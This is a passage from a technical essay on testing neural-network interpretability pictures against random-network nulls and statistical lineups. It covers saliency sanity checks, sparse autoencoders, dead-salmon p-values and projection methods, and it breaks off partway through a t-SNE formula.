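Olah and Jermyn's remaining example, DeepDream, shows how hard it is to complete that list. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the method, which adjusts an image to amplify whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. As *Feature Visualization* formulates it, the algorithm increases the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so an activation of 10 affects the change to the image ten times as much as an activation of 1, other things being equal. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird therefore looks more like one after every step. Olah and Jermyn say that the resulting images are too complex to be noise and that their structure could only have come from the network.

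They are right about the noise, but patterns can also come from other sources, such as the starting photo. In the 2015 post, horizons tended to fill up with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared in images of leaves. Mordvintsev and colleagues removed this influence by starting from random noise, and they called the resulting images "purely the result of the neural network".

Even when optimization starts from noise, the procedure shapes the image, because the result needs constraints to be recognizable. For classes such as "banana", Mordvintsev and colleagues used a prior, a built-in preference for images whose neighbouring pixels are correlated as they are in photographs. The images in *Feature Visualization* needed several such constraints. At each of 2,560 steps, the algorithm shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and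 shifted it again, which suppresses patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. It also used a mathematical description of the image that speeds up the search, but the article leaves open whether this also changes the resulting image.

A striking pattern can also come from the network's architecture, even before training. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, recorded how a network responded to a photo, then adjusted a noise image until it produced the same activations. An untrained network with random weights gave better reconstructions than a trained one, and produced textures almost indistinguishable from natural ones. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) reports that the structure of an untrained image-generating network is enough to help restore damaged images. These results show that natural-looking texture needn't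 come from training. They don't show that DeepDream's patterns come from architecture alone, because in both cases a real image supplied the target.

None of these sources contains information about dogs, though, so a preference for correlated neighbouring pixels can explain why a DeepDream image is smooth, but not why it has snouts and eyes. The network behind the animal images had been trained mostly on photos of animals, while one trained on photos of places produced buildings, even when it started from noise. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) calls the resemblance to animals surprising, since the network was trained only to tell animals apart, not to draw them.

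The 2015 images are illustrations rather than a controlled comparison. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) provides a better check. Nguyen and colleagues used a much stronger prior, an image generator that had learned what natural images look like. They applied it to classifiers trained on images that they had cut up, recoloured or blurred. The neurons trained on cut-up images produced cut-up objects, and the recolouring showed up as well, whereas pictures determined by the prior should have looked natural. They judged this by eye, but the differences matched the networks' training.

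DeepDream's animals are good evidence of something the network learned, while the smoothness and some of the texture are not. Changing the network and seeing what changes in the picture is how these features were separated. A single DeepDream image, however striking, wouldn't have been enough.

Selection by the author is harder to deal with. Researchers keep the tweaks that make feature visualizations more intelligible, which Explainable Intelligent Systems compares to rerunning a statistical analysis until the result becomes significant. They would have kept working on the method if the images had looked like nonsense, so intelligible images can't confirm that the units themselves are intelligible. The animals in the images are no less real, but a gallery of clear images is weak evidence of how much of the network is intelligible.

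### Something is there, but what is it?

Both sides accept that we can be certain a pattern comes from the network without knowing what it means. Olah and Jermyn's criterion explicitly covers structure that nobody understands. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a similar position. It repeats a remark that every science begins with somebody cataloguing rocks, and adds that somebody has to build a theory at some point.

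*Feature Visualization* reports that images optimized for random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of units, often look interpretable too, although less often than images for single units. These images come from a trained network, so they may well reflect something it learned, but an interpretable image isn't evidence that the network uses that particular mixture for anything.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical neuron in a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. The neuron is active for every doctor, and therefore for every man. However clean this pattern is, it can't show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse could. Lee and colleagues think methods that intervene on a network tend to produce more testable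 claims than visualizations do, but they warn that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones.

Mordvintsev and colleagues ran into the same problem with a real network. Their generated images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, and they guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without one. The arm is clearly not noise, and a preference for smooth images wouldn't produce it. But the picture can't show whether the network would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing the network on photos of dumbbells alone and arms alone could settle that.

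## Would the same picture appear if the network had learned nothing?

A researcher who can't list every possible source of a pattern can still remove what the network learned and see whether the pattern still appears. The simplest way is to make a null picture from a copy of the network with random weights. Researchers have argued about what to randomize and how to compare the null picture with the original.

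### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this check on saliency methods that were popular at the time. They first compared saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, with the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. In a photo of a bird, both highlight the bird's outline, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find either picture convincing.

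Most of the methods they tested build on the gradient, which is how much the score for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients is similar but averages the gradient over versions of the image ranging from blank to complete. Guided Backprop computes the gradient backwards from the output, setting negative values to zero along the way. GradCAM produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

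If a saliency map depends on what a network learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues made a trained network's saliency map for one photo, randomized the weights nearest the output, then made the map again and compared the two. They continued towards the input until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a second version of this model-parameter test, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

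In its data-label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could only do this by memorizing, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The paper then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same explanation as before, the explanation can't have been about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

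The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Shuffling the labels did change Guided Backprop's maps, but the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the shape of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomization, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and gradients 3, −1, 2 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 2 and −4. Random gradients of −2, 5, −3 and 1 would give 0, 0, −3 and 1. Both maps are zero where the image is black and nonzero where it is white, so both look like the image.

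Adebayo and colleagues also explained why a gradient can behave like an edge detector. In a network with a single 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. For any filter, including a random one, that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there and changes only near an edge.

### How to measure whether a map changed

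Some of these verdicts depend on the measure of similarity. The maps from Integrated Gradients stayed similar under randomization when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study that counts Integrated Gradients as passing for this reason. GradCAM does worse on SSIM, a measure that compares two images patch by patch. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

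Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM also rewards noise. For each patch, it multiplies a term that compares average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009, two identical patches score 1. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of about 0, so they score 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in networks of this kind resemble noise, which means that the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being noisy.

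Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the output downwards. In the classifier VGG-16, they randomized everything above layer 12. Maps made with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still highlighted hats, faces and the outline of a fish, and still left out the surface of a lake. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave it out before and after the randomization. This explains why a good map may change little when only the upper layers are random, but not why Guided Backprop's maps changed little when every weight was random.

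Yet Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient in a masking test, in which Binder and colleagues blurred patches of the image. It may have done well simply because it outlines the main object, which the network does rely on.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test in this way. Each image in the MNIST dataset contains only a handwritten digit. A correct map from a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map from a random network may well highlight it too. We then learn nothing about the method from the fact that the two maps agree. Photos with one centred object may have the same problem.

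Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image showed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photos for a random one. The plain gradient did the same. Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the network, and they see no reason in these tests to prefer one method over the other.

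They are right about the method, though their evidence is example maps judged by eye. But a viewer still can't learn much from a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary bird photo, because a random network would have produced nearly the same map. This second point matters more for an exploratory picture. A failed check counts against one picture of one input, and the same method may be informative on another input.

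### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using standard analysis methods, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. This happened because the methods tested many small volumes of brain, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look active even when none are.

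*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., ICML 2026) is named after this study. In its simplest example, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A scatter plot of those components, with positive and negative sentences in different colours, could easily be mistaken for evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

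This probably happens because even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, such as "wonderful" and "awful". The comparison with the salmon isn't exact, because the random network's activations do contain information about the review, even though training didn't put it there. The salmon's brain contained no information about emotions, and a correction for multiple tests would have removed the false result.

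### A p-value from random networks

To rule out such results, Méloux and colleagues propose a significance test. The researcher first chooses a number that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. They then make B randomized networks, apply the whole method to each one from scratch, and compute the same number each time. The p-value is

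p = (1 + number of null statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be just one more draw and equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 20 randomized networks, it would come first one time in 21. So the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network ranks above all 20. If even one randomized network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

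Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 20 random reinitializations. They first trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. They also trained probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on 500 sentences. Only the probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple guess.

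Despite the sentiment result, BERT's training may have taught it something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew clearly in the later layers, but a test with 20 random networks can't detect an advantage if even one of them matches the trained network by chance. Testing every layer also raises the salmon study's problem of multiple comparisons. This version of BERT has 12 layers, so a standard correction would divide the threshold by 12, to about 0.004. No result can reach that threshold with fewer than 239 random networks. The part-of-speech result is still believable, since earlier work had also found that accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

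It is easier to run many randomizations when each one takes little compute. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same formula with 999, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. It tests whether patterns extracted from a model of cells match a known map of which genes regulate which others. The null keeps the extracted patterns fixed and rewires the map, while preserving the number of connections into and out of each gene, so there is no need to run the method on 999 new neural networks. But a null of this kind can't show whether an untrained model would have matched the map too.

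### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The most surprising null results so far concern sparse autoencoders. Researchers often present each feature an autoencoder learns as a set of exemplars with a short description, and have a language model score how well the description fits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores fall when the underlying network is random.

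They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of them. One version had random weights everywhere, and another used the weights Pythia had before any training. A third kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model first turns words or pieces of words into, and randomized the rest. As a control, they took the trained network and replaced each embedding with fresh noise every time, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

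They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read examples for each feature and described what activated it. It then saw further examples with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably worse than the trained versions.

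A possible explanation is that text is already sparse before a network processes it, since each sentence contains only a few of all possible words. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. A layer that multiplies by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder may be able to find them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can make activations even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

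The features from trained and random networks did differ in another way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized ones it tended to stay lower, which suggests features that mostly detect one or a few particular words. A description such as "the word *the*" is easy to write and easy to check, so it gets a high score, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

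Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders found something in a trained network, not that the autoencoders found nothing. They also cite earlier work in which scores did distinguish a trained single-layer transformer from a random one, and autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be sparse in the input, so a random network may have less sparsity to pass on.

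In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder without changing the language model. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds a direction for each feature. In one baseline, they froze the decoder at random directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, features from the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

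This is less damning than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 can have a component of 0.8 along its random start and still have a component of 0.6 along a direction it learned. The two fully frozen baselines did worse on several measures. They reconstructed 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the trained autoencoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. But with a frozen decoder, the best single feature for a concept such as sentiment predicted it with 70% accuracy, the same as in the trained autoencoder. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

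Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, one popular design reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A different design recovered 99.9% of the features. So autoencoders can find the right features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

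Other methods distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way of finding features in language models without training an autoencoder. In randomly initialized versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, the method found none of the 175 features it was meant to find, and in a randomly initialized Mistral 7B it found 11. The average score for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones. That gap is large, but there was only one random network per model, so a test that treats each network as one observation could not give a p-value below 1/2. Another pattern in the paper, which concerns the activations as a whole, did appear in the random networks, so the same comparison can support some claims about a network and undermine others.

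### Choosing what to randomize

Each way of making a null keeps some things fixed, and it can't test anything that depends only on those.

| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | What a result better than the null leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Which part of the training made the difference |
| All weights except the embeddings | Also what the network learned about single words | Whether the embeddings had learned something interesting |
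| Labels, before training a new network | Architecture, inputs and the use of training | Whether the original network relies on sensible features |
| Labels, when training a probe | The whole trained network | Whether an untrained network would do as well |
| Directions in activation space, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between points | Whether training shaped the arrangement of the points |

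Randomly rotating a network's activations is a good null for the claim that single units are meaningful. In the maze network, each channel after a rotation would be a mixture of the old channels. If many of these mixtures tracked the cheese as cleanly as channel 55 does, channel 55 would not be evidence that single channels are special. A rotation is a poor null for a scatter plot made with principal component analysis, because it preserves every distance between points and so leaves the plot the same, apart from possible mirror images.

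Keeping the trained embeddings in the randomized network matters when they already contain the information being tested for. Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations, and found that the embeddings alone gave better predictions than guessing. Comparing the model with one whose embeddings were also random would have made it seem that the later layers had added geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

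The size of the random numbers can affect the result. Heap and colleagues gave their random weights the same mean and variance as Pythia's trained weights. By several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained Pythia more closely than Pythia did before training. Matching the variance removes an uninteresting difference in scale, but it also means that the random networks retain some information from training.

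*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports that the choice of null was one of the most consequential decisions in a study of 141 hypotheses. The weakest null shuffled each feature separately across genes, which destroys all relationships between features, so almost any real structure would beat it. A stricter null shuffled labels only among pairs of genes with similar connections and similarly correlated activity, and the strictest check required a result to beat the 95th percentile of every null at once. The most useful null for a picture likewise preserves all the uninteresting properties that might have produced the pattern.

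Méloux and colleagues call ruling out dead salmons "a very low bar for interpretability". Their test is harder to pass than a check for whether the map changes, because a map of pure noise would change from one network to another but wouldn't score better on the trained one. But passing shows only that training improved the score. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and several incompatible explanations can all pass the same test.

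Trim and Grayston's coloured map, which separated mouse, cheese, paths and corners in the maze network's first layer, might not pass even this test. The activations in a first layer depend only on a small patch of the maze around each position. Identical patches get identical activations whatever the weights are, and different patches nearly always get different ones. So an untrained network would probably also produce a map with separate colours for paths and for each type of corner. Deeper layers are harder to predict, and a difference between the trained and untrained maps would be more interesting there. Running PixCol on 20 untrained copies of the network would take little compute. Comparing the maps would be harder, because no standard statistic measures how much a coloured map looks like a maze. The researcher would have to choose a statistic beforehand or ask people to judge the maps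 without knowing which is which.

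## Can viewers pick the real picture out of a set of decoys?

Statisticians have a standard method for this called a lineup, after the police identity parade. The researcher hides the real picture among null pictures and asks a viewer which one is most different from the others. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed the method for plots of data. It suits exploratory pictures because it can test a visible pattern even when nobody has a number that measures it.

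### How a lineup works

The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, such as "these two quantities are unrelated", and a way of generating data for which it is true. A program generates 19 such datasets, draws each one in the same way as the real data, and puts the real picture at a random position among the 20. The viewer picks one and says why. If the null hypothesis is also true of the real data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real picture, so a correct pick gives p = 0.05.

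In one example, Buja and colleagues plotted housing costs in American cities against how mild the climate is. They made the decoys by shuffling the housing costs among the cities, which keeps all the values but destroys any relationship with climate. The real plot has a slight upward trend and two clusters, coastal California and the Pacific Northwest. Nobody had to define a cluster or predict one before the test. Clusters, curves and gaps can also appear in the decoys by chance, so the 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck applies whatever feature the viewer notices.

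Viewers must not have seen the real picture before, because they might recognize it. This normally rules out the person who made it. Buja and colleagues make an exception for analysts, who can take their own lineup once if the program first shows them the real picture as one of the 20. That wouldn't work with Trim's hyperbrush, since the user has to look at the map while colouring it.

Buja and colleagues also describe a training exercise, the Rorschach, in which the analyst looks at null pictures and reports any structure in them. Every report is a false alarm. Somebody who sees corridors in 6 of 20 maps from random networks should be wary of any corridors they see in the real map. The exercise works best if the analyst thinks the real picture might be in the series.

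### What several viewers add

If K viewers pick independently, the probability that at least k of them pick the real picture by chance is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) (1/20)ⁱ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to K

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers out of K. (Buja and colleagues print P(X ≤ k), but their own example needs P(X ≥ k).) With five viewers, the probability that nobody picks the real picture is 0.774 and the probability that exactly one does is 0.204. That leaves about 0.023 for two or more, so two correct picks out of five are stronger evidence than one out of one, even though most of the viewers were wrong.

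Viewers who see the same 20 pictures don't choose independently. The real picture may be the oddest of the 20 by luck, and then everybody tends to pick it. In the extreme case where all viewers find the same things odd, asking five people is no better than asking one. Giving each viewer fresh decoys helps, but they all still see the same real picture. Five viewers who find the same things odd will all pick it only if it is odder than all 5 × 19 = 95 decoys, which happens by chance one time in 96.

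| If the real picture is no different from the decoys | At least 2 of 5 pick it | At least 3 of 5 pick it | All 5 pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers pick independently | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| Viewers have identical tastes, with fresh decoys for each | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Viewers have identical tastes and share the same decoys | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Real viewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, tested whether the result of the 2012 US presidential election was consistent with the polls. They showed one lineup to 72 people, and 12 picked the real result. The binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but they report 0.0077 after adjusting for dependence.

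*Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference* (VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, 2021) describes a calculation that allows for some decoys being more eye-catching than others. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) recommends also changing the decoys from viewer to viewer, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky set.

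### How much viewers miss

The power of a lineup is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Suppose each viewer has a 30% chance of picking the real picture when it contains a pattern. With one viewer, the power is 30%. With five independent viewers, at least two of whom must pick the real picture to reject the null hypothesis, the power is 47%. With 20 viewers, at least four of whom must pick it, the power is 89%.

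Majumder, Hofmann and Cook found in ten online experiments that viewers' skill varied substantially, while demographic differences such as age and education had no large effect. With practice, people got faster but not more accurate. So a researcher probably needs several viewers, but they may not need to be experts.

*Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs* (Hofmann, Follett and colleagues, 2012) proposes that lineups can also compare two ways of drawing the same data. The more powerful design is the one in which more viewers find the real data.

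*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared lineups with conventional tests on simulated data. The lineups performed about as well as the conventional tests, and better when the effect was large or when the data were contaminated, which violates the conventional tests' assumptions.

In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison on residual plots, which show what a statistical model failed to predict. A curve in such a plot means the model missed a curved relationship, and an uneven spread means its errors are larger in some places than in others. They collected 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups from 443 people. In the main comparison, every real plot had a defect, though often a faint one. The conventional test for curves detected 69% of the curved patterns, and the lineups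 detected 32%. For uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. The lineups caught only one defect that the conventional test missed.

Li and colleagues count this in favour of lineups, because defects too faint to see rarely matter in practice. But they judge which defects matter partly by looking at example plots, which favours visual tests. Their argument also may not apply to neural networks, where 11 of 128 channels can steer a mouse through a maze. If viewers can't find the real picture, the network may still have learned something that the picture shows only faintly. A better argument for lineups is that the researcher doesn't need to know the shape of the pattern. The conventional test for curves, at its recommended setting, did much worse on the most complicated curve because the setting didn't suit that curve.

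### Significant is not the same as visible

A correct pick also doesn't mean that the pattern was easy to see. In the election lineup, 60 of the 72 viewers picked a decoy, yet the result was significant. A viewer could also see clear groups in the real plot and still pick a decoy. Buja and colleagues used measurements of 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia patients to find the two-dimensional view that best separates three types of the disease. With so many more genes than patients, their method can separate almost any grouping, so most of the decoys with shuffled labels also showed separate groups, though the real plot separated them best.

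Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Colour Blinded by the Noise* that lineups are unsuitable for measuring whether a viewer can see a signal. To find out which maps hide patterns that are too uncertain to trust, they adapted the colour-blindness test in which people look for a digit among coloured dots. They gave 137 people 125 such images, varying the amount of noise and the difference between the digit and its background. As the underlying values became more uncertain, the digit stayed about as visible in ordinary coloured maps but faded, as it should, in maps that showed random samples of the possible values.

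Mason and colleagues want viewers to be able to respond to a pattern without interpreting it or knowing in advance what it might be, as they can in a lineup. They had to give up some of this because their participants knew to look for a digit. Some participants guessed at the slightest hint of a digit, while others answered only when they could make out the whole shape. In a lineup, everyone has to pick something unless the researcher lets them decline.

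### Checking a model instead of seeking significance

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, question the idea that exploration is free of models. A pattern is surprising only if the viewer expected something else, and that expectation is a model, even if nobody has written it down. In their view, someone looking at a plot is doing a rough model check by comparing the data with what the model would produce. In a Bayesian version, the analyst writes the model down, fits it, generates data from it and sees where those data differ from the real data. Gelman returned to the theme in a 2025 blog post, *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing*.

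Buja and colleagues also generate decoys from fitted models when they look for a model's defects. These model checks share many steps with lineups, which give a p-value for the hypothesis that the real data came from the null. But a model check is meant to show what is wrong with the model, so that the analyst can improve it and look again.

This matters for neural networks because the usual null hypothesis is that training taught the network nothing, and hardly anybody believes that about a network that works. Rejecting it rules out a dead salmon but shows little else. A researcher could instead generate decoys from the best current account of a layer. Suppose that, on this account, the middle layer of the maze network records only walls, paths and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The researcher could fit a simple model that predicts the activations from those four things, add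 noise of realistic size and draw the result. If viewers can still pick out the real map, the account is missing something, and their reasons may suggest what. If Trim's "melt fill" idea is right, they should mention missing dead ends.

Hullman and Gelman also warn that software designed to make patterns easy to find can lead users to overlook variation and draw conclusions that the data don't support. They suggest that such software let users compare the data with null and other reference distributions. A tool like ndisp could do this with a button that applies the current colouring procedure to a random network.

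### A lineup for a coloured activation map

The following hypothetical study tests whether training causes the visible structure in a coloured map of the maze network's middle layer, which has 16 × 16 positions.

The closest precedent comes from geography. In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) hid a map of cancer deaths in Texas among five decoys, simulated on the assumption that nearby places are no more alike than distant ones. If one viewer picks the real map out of the six, p = 1/6, or about 0.17, so a convincing result would need several viewers. Their null hypothesis would also be too easy to reject for a neural network, because neighbouring positions in a layer respond to overlapping parts of the maze, so even a random network's map has smooth regions. The decoys should therefore come from networks with the same architecture and random weights, all running on the same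 maze.

The colouring has to be automatic. If Trim chose the colours by hand for the trained network and a program chose them for the others, viewers might detect his effort rather than the network's training. A program could instead handle each network separately, showing the first three principal components of its activations in this layer as red, green and blue. The particular colours would then be arbitrary in all 20 maps.

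Five viewers who have never seen a map of the trained network would each be shown that map in a lineup with maps of 19 new random networks, so the test needs 95 random networks. The maps would have no labels, and the maze would not appear beside them. The researcher would ask which map is most different and why. Asking "which map shows the corridors most clearly?" might raise the test's power, but it would test only for corridors. The researcher would also decide in advance how many correct picks to require. Three out of five is sensible, because chance produces at least that many less than 5% of the time, whether the viewers choose independently or have identical tastes.

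Anyone who develops several colouring methods should choose one before running the test, because ten independent lineups at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

If the viewers can pick out the real map, training has changed something visible in it. Their success doesn't establish that the map shows the cheese, or that the network uses what the map shows. The viewers' reasons matter because "there is a bright spot in one corridor" suggests an experiment, while "it looks less grainy" mostly doesn't.

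### When the decoys differ in the wrong way

A viewer can also pick the right map for an uninteresting reason. Suppose the trained network's activations range from 0 to 30 and the random networks' from 0 to 0.4. On a shared colour scale, the trained network's map will be vivid and the other 19 almost uniform, so any viewer will find it, whatever its layout. Buja and colleagues include a similar case, a chart of restaurant tips among decoys drawn from a bell curve. The real chart is obviously different because it has peaks at whole and half dollars, so the useful part of a viewer's answer is the explanation.

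An irrelevant feature can also hide a real pattern. In another example from Buja and colleagues, the plots show how wages rise with experience in three groups, and the decoys assign people to groups at random. Some decoys dip dramatically at the right-hand edge, where there are few data, and Buja and colleagues suspect many readers will pick one of those instead of the real plot. An activation map may have a similar problem at its border, where the network's filters extend past the edge of the image.

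Replacing each value with its rank within its own map removes differences in contrast. The values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and so do 0, 2, 9 and 30. All the maps then use the same shades equally often. But ranking could also remove the evidence. A channel like 55, which is active mainly where the cheese is, might have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 30. After ranking, the cheese is only one step brighter than the next-brightest position. Whether contrast is irrelevant therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who thinks training produces a few strong activations shouldn't remove it.

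The researcher can check for such problems before recruiting viewers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues predict whether a lineup will be easy or hard by calculating the distance between the real plot and the decoys. One such distance is found by dividing each plot into cells, counting the points in each cell and adding up the squared differences between the counts. For coloured maps, the researcher could measure the contrast and graininess of all 20, and would have reason to worry if the trained network's map had the most extreme value of either.

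A second lineup, shown to different people, could test whether viewers rely on layout or contrast. It would use the same 20 maps with the pixels shuffled within each one, which keeps every colour but destroys the layout. If viewers can still pick out the trained network's map, they are recognizing it by its colours or contrast, and success in the first lineup is not evidence that training shaped the layout.

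## Does a map of activations show the network or the drawing method?

In a lineup, the same method draws the real picture and the decoys, so a pattern that the method creates can appear in all of them. This is a particular problem for projections, because some methods move the high-dimensional points freely to fit them onto a plane, which can produce clusters that are weak or absent in the activations. A viewer can still learn from such a map, but only if they know which properties of the data the method preserves.

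### What four methods keep and distort

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a flat map by projecting the points onto the two directions in which they spread out most. Projection can't lengthen distances, so a gap on the page is at least as wide in the full space. But points that overlap on the page may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes examples in which the first two components held 49% of the variance in preprocessed gene measurements from mouse brain cells, but less than 7% in a language model's vectors for paragraphs of text.

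The Grand Tour is an animation that moves smoothly through many such shadows from different angles. Points that stay together throughout are probably close in the full space. This works well with ten dimensions but badly with thousands. If the centres of two round clusters are 10 standard deviations apart in a 10-dimensional space, they typically appear about 10 × √(2/10) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations apart in a random flat view, which is easy to see. In a space with 32,768 dimensions, like the maze network's layer, they appear only about 0.08 standard deviations apart and overlap almost completely. And as with the leukaemia data, when there are far more dimensions than points, some view will separate almost any grouping, so even a real gap may not be meaningful.

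t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up most distances in order to keep neighbours together. For each point i, it converts the distance d to every other point j into a share:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

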